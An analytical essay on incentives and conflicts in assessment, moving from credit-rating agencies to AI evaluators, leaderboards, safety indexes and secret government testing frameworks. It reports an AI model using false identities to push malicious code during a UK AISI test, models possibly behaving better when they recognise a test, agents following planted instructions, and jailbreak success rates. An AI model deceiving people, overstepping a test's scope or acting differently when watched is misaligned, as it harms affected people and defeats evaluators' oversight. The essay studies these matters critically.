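A 2011 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations includes internal messages that show this pressure. In May 2004, an S&P employee wrote that the agency had just lost a large mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P had demanded much more protection against losses than Moody's had. That August, another S&P message described a meeting about changing the criteria for some collateralized debt obligations "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

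Former Moody's managers described the same thing to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, in testimony that Griffin and colleagues quote. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a team rating CDOs, said he had been able to refuse only one "particularly questionable deal" while in charge. The banker took it to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

In the best-known message, an analyst wrote of one deal in April 2007 that it "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. The regulator had looked through more than two million emails, and critics were quoting only a few. That would be a good defence if the emails were the only evidence, but there is also a pattern of adjustments across hundreds of deals. Together, the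 emails and the adjustments help to explain why S&P and Moody's departed from their models.

### Where reputation held and where it failed

The agencies usually answer that selling false grades would destroy their own business, because a rating has value only while investors believe it. A Moody's executive said in 1995 that preserving the agency's track record was its "bread and butter". Becker and Milbourn cite research on Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002 that found concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

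This argument is somewhat persuasive for ordinary corporate bonds, where the estimated effects of having issuers pay and of competition between agencies are each less than one rating step. Many people outside the agencies also study large companies' public accounts, so an absurd rating would stand out.

CDOs and mortgage securities lacked most of these restraints. Outsiders had little information for checking a grade, and few deals failed while house prices rose. The business was also very profitable, and Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In a sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Losing one of them would have hurt an agency immediately, while the damage from a bad grade might come years later. According to the Senate report, more than 90% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities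 issued in 2006 and 2007 later fell below investment grade.

### The US government disputes its own grade

An assessed party can also pressure an assessor it doesn't pay. S&P's 2011 rating of the United States was unsolicited, meaning the government had not commissioned it. On Friday 5 August, after a long fight in Congress over the limit on federal borrowing, S&P told the Treasury that it was about to lower the country's rating from AAA to AA+.

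Treasury officials read the draft that afternoon and found an error. The Congressional Budget Office had measured the savings in a new budget law against one projection of spending, but S&P had mistakenly subtracted them from another in which spending grew faster. This overstated deficits over ten years by about $2 trillion. S&P accepted the correction, rewrote its explanation and announced the downgrade the same evening.

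S&P was right to change the figure, because the Treasury was right about the arithmetic. The dispute is about whether S&P should also have changed its conclusion. John Bellows, a senior Treasury official, wrote that S&P had dropped an economic justification from its draft and then made politics the main reason. If a $2 trillion change left the conclusion the same, a reader could reasonably wonder how much it had depended on the numbers.

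S&P replied that its rating depended mostly on the next three to five years, over which the error made little difference. Correcting it lowered the forecast for government debt in 2015 from 81% to 79% of national income, and the forecast for 2021 from 93% to 85%. S&P also said that the fight over the borrowing limit had shown American policymaking to be less stable and predictable. These reasons are coherent, but S&P would have been more convincing if it had taken a few days to reconsider. Moody's and Fitch kept their top grades for the United States at the time.

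In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion over its pre-crisis ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. S&P called the lawsuit retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of US government debt. Harold McGraw, the chairman of its parent company, told the court that Timothy Geithner, then Treasury Secretary, had phoned him three days after the downgrade and said the government would look at S&P's conduct very carefully. Geithner's spokeswoman denied that he had threatened S&P or taken any step to prompt retaliation.

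The Justice Department said its investigation had begun in November 2009, almost two years before the downgrade. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion and withdrew its allegation of retaliation, accepting that the documents it had obtained from the government did not support it. Moody's, which had not downgraded the country, paid almost $864 million in 2017 to settle similar claims. This evidence favours the government's account. Even so, an agency that rates a government is subject to that government's regulators and prosecutors, and it may expect retaliation whether or not any is planned. Publicly funded AI assessors are in a similar position when they judge the policy of the government that funds them.

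### Who pays and who chooses in AI

METR refuses money from AI developers, and the UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded. OpenAI has said that it offers payment to its outside testers, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the result. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes an assessor's most direct reason to soften its findings, but the hope of another contract may still give it one.

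Other business with the assessed party can influence an assessor as much as a fee. Bolton and colleagues note that rating agencies sold consulting services to the issuers they rated. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture, one of its outside evaluators, announced a joint business to help other firms adopt Claude. An evaluator with that kind of partnership has a stake in the developer's success even if it does the evaluation for free.

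Even when an assessor refuses payment, the developer nearly always decides who gets access, and a developer that dislikes a report can invite a different assessor next time. The evidence from CDO ratings suggests that this possibility can affect a judgement before anyone mentions it. It doesn't show that the effect is as large in AI, because a nonprofit such as METR has no shareholders to satisfy.

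The calculation for ratings shopping applies to any estimate with random error. Suppose attackers can get past a model's safeguards 30% of the time, and five assessors each estimate this rate with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A company that published only the lowest estimate would report about 21% on average, even if all five assessors were honest. Nobody has shown that an AI company has commissioned several risk assessments and hidden the worse ones. Detailed assessments take months, which would make this expensive, and they rarely address exactly the same question. It would be easier to repeat short, standard tests and hide the worse results.

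Reputation is probably a weaker restraint on AI assessors than on rating agencies. An agency grades thousands of bonds, and some of them default, so its grades can be checked against outcomes. An assessor that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100 will almost certainly see no catastrophe that year, and so will an assessor that gets the number right. A good record on rare disasters is therefore very weak evidence of an assessor's honesty or skill, and oversight has to rely more on checking its methods and evidence.

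### Selective scores on an AI leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI involves Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena and now Arena), a popularity ranking. Users compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Companies advertise these scores heavily, though they measure what users like, not how dangerous a model is.

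Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, while the researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competing developer that had submitted models to the ranking, and they disclosed this.

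To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. A developer would gain in both cases by hiding the lower score.

The organisers rejected the criticism. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise, because their margins of error overlapped. It also said that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had room for. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the organisers called it "a positive thing" if testing helped developers suit people's preferences.

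The gap was indeed noise, but noise benefits a developer that publishes only its best score. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10 if they are the usual 95% intervals. By the same calculation as for credit ratings, the better score from two identical copies would overstate the model's true score by about 6 points, and the best of 27 by about 20. Collecting more votes for each copy would reduce the error and therefore the bias.

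Singh and colleagues suggested a larger effect, but their figures differ. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of their simulation, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. The critique's own simulation, which used identical submissions, found an effect about ten times smaller than claimed. The direction of the bias is clear, but its size depends on the number of votes and on how much the versions actually differ.

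When versions of a model do differ, choosing the best is partly legitimate. A developer that tests ten versions and releases the most popular one has made a better product, at least for the users who rated them. That justification fails if customers get a different version. In April 2025, Meta promoted a high score for an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public.

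Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy, updated on 30 April 2026, requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test before release is identical to the one they intend to release. Arena removes the model if the public version differs, or if the public can't use it within two weeks of the score appearing. Another version of the policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires developers to keep the model available for testing for at least 30 days.

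These rules make it much harder to advertise one model's score and release another. They would not by themselves stop a developer from testing 27 versions and releasing the one with the luckiest score. To prevent that, Singh and colleagues had proposed publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each developer to a set number of versions at a time, perhaps three.

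## Public rebuttals and unanswered findings

After publication, the assessed party can no longer edit an assessment but can still influence how readers interpret it. The party can dispute the measurements or what they mean, publish a rival account, fix the problem, or say nothing.

Disputes over what a result means are common because many results support more than one reading. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht calls this a "rabbit-duck" problem, after the drawing that people can see as either animal. Suppose a model refuses 97 of 100 requests for help with an attack. The developer can truthfully say that the model blocks nearly all of them, and a critic that a persistent attacker needs about 33 attempts on average.

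Critics can also attack the assessor. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators had faced attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. Such ties give readers a reason to check a finding carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

### Mistral's objection to its grade

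The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) ranked the French developer Mistral last of nine companies. Mistral complained that the method was unfair to developers like itself.

Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute gave the experts public documents, news reports and benchmark results gathered up to 3 June, and companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Experts graded the domains they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

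| Company | Overall grade (score) | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

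Mistral's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and run or retrain it. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said the index penalises this approach. It argued that the businesses using its models decide how to train them further and can build in the controls they need. Mistral also said it is a risk for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

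Openness does count against Mistral on at least one indicator, which covers whether a developer prevents users from training away a model's safeguards. A company can do that if it runs the model only on its own computers, but largely can't once it releases the weights. Watermarking, which marks AI output so that others can detect it, raises a similar difficulty because people running their own copy of a model can often switch it off. Both indicators belong to the current-harms domain, where Mistral got an F.

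But they can't explain Mistral's overall grade. Its score of 0.33 means its six domain scores add up to about 2. If the institute dropped current harms, the other five would average at most 0.4, still well below the 0.7 needed for a D−. Even with a B− for current harms, the best grade any company got in that domain, Mistral would have scored only between 0.66 and 0.78 overall. Alibaba and Z.ai, which also release open-weight models, both got a C− for current harms, ahead of Meta.

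The institute advised Mistral to publish a full safety framework, engage seriously with existential risk and improve its weak benchmark results. Mistral could do all of this without withdrawing any models. Careful testing before release arguably matters more for an open-weight developer, because it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Mistral's wider point about scrutiny has some merit, because outsiders can study an open-weight model without asking permission or risking a suspended account. The institute gives some credit for this in an indicator on support for external research, which includes access to models. Someone who gave outside scrutiny more weight could reasonably give Mistral a higher grade, but probably not a good one.

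Mistral could have raised stronger objections. The experts chose how to weight the indicators and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the fine-tuning indicator contributed to the F. The institute also acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which is a political position more than a safety practice.

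The choice of experts is also open to question. Axios noted that several of them share strong concerns about advanced AI. Another expert, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The institute says it selected people without conflicts of interest. OpenAI finished second, whether or not that history affected the grades.

The survey gave companies a chance to fill gaps in the public record, and the four that didn't return it ranked lowest. Not answering directly lowered their scores on one indicator and left the experts with less evidence. But a company with little safety work to report also has less reason to answer, so the survey doesn't show how much not answering lowered their overall scores. Mistral's complaint would be more convincing if the company had used the survey to describe its customers' controls.

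### What OpenAI asks of evaluators

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI says it wants evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing, describe the tools and budget they gave the model, and check for known sources of error. It set out these demands in general terms, which makes them more credible than objections a company thinks of after seeing its own result.

Much of this is sound science, and some of it makes adverse findings more likely. A model's performance depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and the ability to retry. If a model with a poor harness fails to carry out a cyberattack, the evaluator has learned little about what a better-equipped attacker could do. A complaint about weak tools can therefore undermine a reassuring result about dangerous capabilities, but not an alarming one, because a better harness would hardly make the model less capable.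 OpenAI accepts this and says evaluators should describe scores that are still rising with the budget as a lower bound.

OpenAI also held up as an example a test in which its own safeguards failed. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that strengthened the attack.

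The demand about attackers' budgets is easier to misuse. OpenAI warned that a safeguard test can overstate a problem "if given too much budget". This is true, since an attack that costs a million dollars is weak evidence of what a lone amateur could do. But there is no agreed budget for a realistic attacker, so a company could call almost any successful attack unrealistic. The company and the evaluator could prevent this by agreeing on a budget before the test. The evaluator could also report the cost of each success, which OpenAI recommends for capability tests. An attack that works 2% of the time at $50 an attempt costs about $2,500 per success, and readers can judge who would pay that.

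Contamination is another legitimate concern that a company could exploit to dismiss a finding of dangerous capability. If the training data included the test questions, the model's score will overstate its ability. Evaluators can write new questions or check whether the model reproduces details of the old ones, but only the developer can search the training data. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that such control over information lets leading AI companies largely dictate even how people interpret the results. A company that faults an evaluator for not ruling out contamination should be willing to search the data itself and publish what it finds.

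Its request that capability evaluators run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex is reasonable, because many customers use them that way. But the lack of a Codex test would be a poor reason to reject an independent researcher's finding that a model behaved dangerously in another program. The playbook also lets evaluators leave out details for security or confidentiality reasons. A company that insisted on such an omission would have little basis for criticizing the report as incomplete.

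A model's ability to recognise a test can support arguments against both favourable and adverse findings. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison samples. OpenAI cited this as a reason for caution about a result that favoured it. A company could use the same argument to dispute an adverse finding, saying that its model misbehaved only because it thought the test was a game.

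OpenAI's playbook doesn't settle how to handle that argument, because a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. UK AISI and Anthropic both had to deal with the argument a few months later.

### Two accounts of the July 2026 test

During a UK AISI cyber test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI disclosed this on 4 August, and both it and Anthropic published deeper analyses on 23 October.

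Anthropic and UK AISI each had something to defend, and Anthropic could have blamed the test while UK AISI blamed the model. Anthropic had trained the model. UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards, and some of the instructions mistakenly ruled out the route that the testers had meant models to take.

In August, Anthropic and UK AISI both responded cautiously. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said there was a need for a "broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely. This put the emphasis on the test, though the company also promised its own investigation. UK AISI said it was not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real. It also accepted some responsibility, writing that its "evaluation design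 choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

By October, UK AISI's and Anthropic's accounts agreed on the main facts. UK AISI had run seven models 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. UK AISI found no real-world harm from the actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two accounts and reports that both found Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than the other models they compared it with, and that newer models did much better.

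The accounts differ more in emphasis. Anthropic examined the records of the nine runs, one of them in detail. In the opening paragraph of its account, it explains that UK AISI had chosen to allow internet access and has since changed that practice. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but judged that the model departed somewhat less from its assigned task than in a case Anthropic had published in September.

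UK AISI put more effort into finding out why the model acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They therefore advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thinks the setting is simulated.

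UK AISI's choice of subject also affected what readers learned about each party. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the October report, covers only the alignment failures, and UK AISI described its security changes separately. Anyone who read only this report would learn little about the institute's own mistakes, which it had admitted in August. The report concentrates on Mythos 5 because its behaviour was the most severe. It mentions similar results in models from other companies but does not investigate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way.

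The clearest disagreement concerns the newer models. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, while UK AISI said it could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* had reported Anthropic's finding in September that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for the earlier model. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new model is no better than the old one and acts harmfully in 80% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, but in 10% when it does. If it suspects a test in 70% of runs, its overall rate will be 31%, which looks like a large improvement. Better training could produce the same fall, so the overall rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

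There is little sign that either organisation softened the other's account. Both came to view the model more adversely between August and October, and they published their disagreement about the newer models. UK AISI had some reason to be gentle, since Anthropic had by then kept a later model out of its pre-release testing. The two organisations coordinated publication, so they may have discussed each other's conclusions. Even so, UK AISI published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, and Anthropic told its readers about UK AISI's part in the incident.

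Anthropic also responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening containment and monitoring, according to eWeek. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed UK AISI's incident alongside three of the company's own. Companies do not often connect a change so openly to an outsider's finding.

### Findings without a public response

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how often companies do so. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

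Most of these findings did not call for a company to act. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings they could track. Each had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe what might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for a specific and proportionate public response to each of the 179 findings, and found none for 154 (86.0%). A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding.

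Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives dangerous advice when users write in a rare language. The company would meet the definition if it retrained its filter on that language and publicly credited the evaluator. Making the same change without mentioning the evaluator wouldn't count, nor would a statement that the company takes safety seriously or a rebuttal like Mistral's.

The study is harder for companies to dismiss because it uses the developers' own frameworks, which list hazards the companies had said they cared about. This approach also excludes harms that those frameworks ignore. Some of the coding required judgement, particularly about whether a response was proportionate, so a stricter or more lenient coder could have reached a somewhat different percentage.

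The study doesn't show that companies left 86% of the problems unfixed. Some companies may have fixed a problem privately because an announcement could point attackers to a weakness that still exists in older versions, or give someone suing the company an admission to quote. Others may have announced a fix without saying who prompted it, because several evaluators had reported the same flaw or the company had found it first. Companies also had less than three months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out.

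The researchers found a qualifying response to 25 of the 179 significant findings, but companies may have fixed others without announcing it. If they had fixed another 65, they would have dealt with slightly more than half. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the number of unannounced fixes is closer to five or to a hundred. Even for the 25 public responses, a company's announcement doesn't prove that the mitigation worked unless someone tests the model again.

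The definition also leaves out some useful effects of assessment. Anthropic's revision of its public sabotage risk report after METR's criticism gave readers better information, but a corrected document isn't obviously a mitigation. An outside finding might also persuade a company to delay a model the public doesn't know about.

Even so, an assessor can't retest a fix it doesn't know about, and customers can't tell whether they are still exposed to the problem. Companies also have a reason to stay silent, since a rebuttal draws more attention to an adverse finding and gives critics something to test, as Mistral's did. A company that says nothing may face no further questions.

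Casper and colleagues found documented use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. If companies had to reply in writing, even confidentially, assessors could tell whether a problem had been fixed without an announcement or ignored.

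## Governments that withhold or steer assessments

A government may own the text of an assessment it dislikes, whereas a company usually has to deal with an outside assessor who wrote the text and wants to publish it. One department can pay for an assessment, have its own staff do the work, and have written the rules being assessed. It can then shelve the report without asking anyone, and the public may never learn that the report existed.

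Unlike companies, governments can also classify evidence, and they control the budgets of publicly funded assessors. But the public has some remedies against a government that it doesn't have against a company. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency must give its records to anyone who asks or cite a legal exemption for withholding them, and a court can review that decision.

A company nearly always wants its own model to look safer. A government may want a finding softened because it embarrasses domestic firms or official policy, as the US Treasury did when S&P downgraded the country's debt. It may also want a finding made harsher because it concerns a rival country.

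### The unpublished red-teaming report

In August 2025 Will Knight reported in WIRED that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, had never published a report on an October 2024 test of AI systems. The test was a red-teaming exercise, in which people play attackers to find a system's weaknesses. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised it at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia.

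*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account, reports that the red teamers came from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online round, which any adult living in the United States could enter. Four companies had applied to have their systems attacked. The exercise aimed to find weaknesses in those systems and to test whether AI 600-1, a NIST document that lists the risks of generative AI and suggests ways to reduce them, was useful for finding such weaknesses. NIST was therefore testing its own guidance along with the companies' products.

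*Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, The Decoder's summary of the WIRED story, reports that the teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot tell from the count how many of the methods were trivial or serious, and only the report could show how they were divided among the four systems.

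The testers also reportedly found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use. If a chatbot tells a lonely user that it will miss them, one tester might count this as fostering an unhealthy emotional bond and another might not, so the number of failures would depend on who was testing. Companies that had adopted AI 600-1 had good reason to want to know this, but the finding was also a criticism of the agency that had to decide whether to publish it.

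Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report was never published, noted that the date was January 2025, and told readers to draw their own conclusions. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

The sources for the motive are anonymous, and they describe caution under the outgoing administration, before Trump took office. Their account isn't evidence that anyone on Trump's side ordered the report withheld. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the agency's usual reluctance may partly explain why the report was withheld. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, and another theory is that the government had shifted its focus to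 weapons of mass destruction.

NIST has since published related work. In November 2025, well into the new administration, it issued Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, which covers the pilot programme whose online round had supplied the Arlington testers. That pilot also took place in autumn 2024, so a year's delay was evidently not unusual. CAISI later wrote publicly about a large competition to attack AI agents, in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The administration plainly had no general objection to red teaming, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more of it.

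The ARIA pilot used harmless settings such as meal planning and film spoilers, while the Arlington exercise applied a risk framework from which the Action Plan called for removing terms such as "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Officials may have disliked the subject, or they may have seen little point in publishing a critique of a document they were about to rewrite. The second reason is weak, because someone rewriting a document would want to read about its known faults. The political explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A year after the event, Kennedy and colleagues still called their sponsor "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

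### The secret testing framework of 2026

The Arlington exercise tested products already in use. In June 2026 the US government set up a process for examining the most capable models before release, and it withheld the rules from the public too.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, requires agencies to develop a classified set of tests of AI models' cyberattack and defence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model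 early to strengthen their defences.

Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't require the agencies to publish anything. In an earlier round of government tests, the public depended on OpenAI for news of the results. CyberScoop relied on the company's blog when it reported that NIST's work had found two novel vulnerabilities.

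Officials finished the White House's AI vetting framework by the 1 August deadline. It exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, so it doesn't cover leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. These companies, the main ones to be assessed, have therefore read rules that their smaller competitors and the public have not. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours the large firms.

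The order describes the scheme as voluntary and rules out any licensing requirement. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and waited for official approval before a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Its author, Adam Conner, made a similar case for Lawfare in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

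Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the Trump administration's AI testing framework in August and sued in September. It wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first sent 132 pages, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said revealed the framework "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still refused to release the key documents.

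On 30 October, the White House refused to release 30 AI framework records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, and the last column of the table contains an assessment of the security case for withholding each one.

| Withheld records | Government's grounds | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
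| The framework, 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation and legal advice | A good deal from test methods or thresholds, very little from deadlines and procedures |
| A draft executive order, 7 pages, cited as the record on legal authority | Internal deliberation and legal advice | Almost nothing |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 46 pages | National security, the cybersecurity law, confidential business information | Which organisations hold unreleased models and are worth breaking into |

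Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing test tasks could contaminate training data and publishing a list of partners would help spies. But the government says it can't separate out any part for release, and it is hard to believe that a seven-page framework contains nothing safe to publish, such as an explanation of how a company can appeal.

The official position may also have changed. Constantin reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The national-security exemption that the government invoked in October applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework between August and October, or it may contain thresholds that were already classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

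Critics on the right and the left worry that such a scheme could be used politically. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that a regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power". The Center for American Progress imagined the Republican National Committee receiving a new model before an election while its Democratic counterpart did not. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. The action against Anthropic is the closest thing to evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said only that it was hard to tell whether officials had acted for safety or out of dislike for the company, because the government's relationship with Anthropic was already strained. Transformer also called the decision arbitrary because officials had applied no formal test or agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress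 accepted that the action may have been legitimate.

The security case for withholding records is strongest for the names of trusted partners, but those names would also show any favouritism. Publishing them would be risky, but if they were withheld from everyone, nobody could confirm or dispel the suspicion. Freedom-of-information law allows a judge to read them in private, and a congressional committee could do the same. The government can cite a lawyer's privilege to withhold the draft order, but keeping the legal basis for a power secret doesn't protect anyone from a cyberattack.

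### American tests of Chinese models

The government has been much more forthcoming about the weaknesses of Chinese models. At the end of September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1). It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

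The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. CAISI calculated that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In one test, CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a job for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the instructions, and some sent phishing emails or gave away login details in the simulation. In another test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading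 Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The ratios are hard to interpret without their base rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a business choosing a model would react differently to each. The figures of 94% and 8% are more informative because they give both levels.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's tests of DeepSeek as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that DeepSeek lagged far behind, which is a blunt but fair description of the results in software and cyber tasks. He also said that the weaknesses showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That claim goes well beyond the data, because CAISI had tested one company from one country, and its results are not evidence about French or South Korean models.

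They also don't show that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak because the company is Chinese. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. They got past R1's safeguards every time, but also succeeded 96% of the time with Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, and 26% of the time with OpenAI's o1-preview. How much a developer had invested in safeguards looks at least as important as its nationality.

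Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, attacked the evaluation as politics presented as science. He pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden back door and no theft of data, and argued that it blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's online service and running a downloaded model on one's own computer. This is a good objection to the alarm around the announcement. It doesn't refute the agent-hijacking result, since a company that runs the model on its own machines would still have an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

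Politics influenced CAISI's choice of questions more than its measurements. The Action Plan had directed CAISI to test Chinese models for party talking points and censorship. Even if CAISI measured this accurately, readers could get a lopsided picture, because it reported no matching test of whether American models repeat misleading claims by the US government. A fairer design would test every model on false claims from several governments and report how often each model repeats each government's claims.

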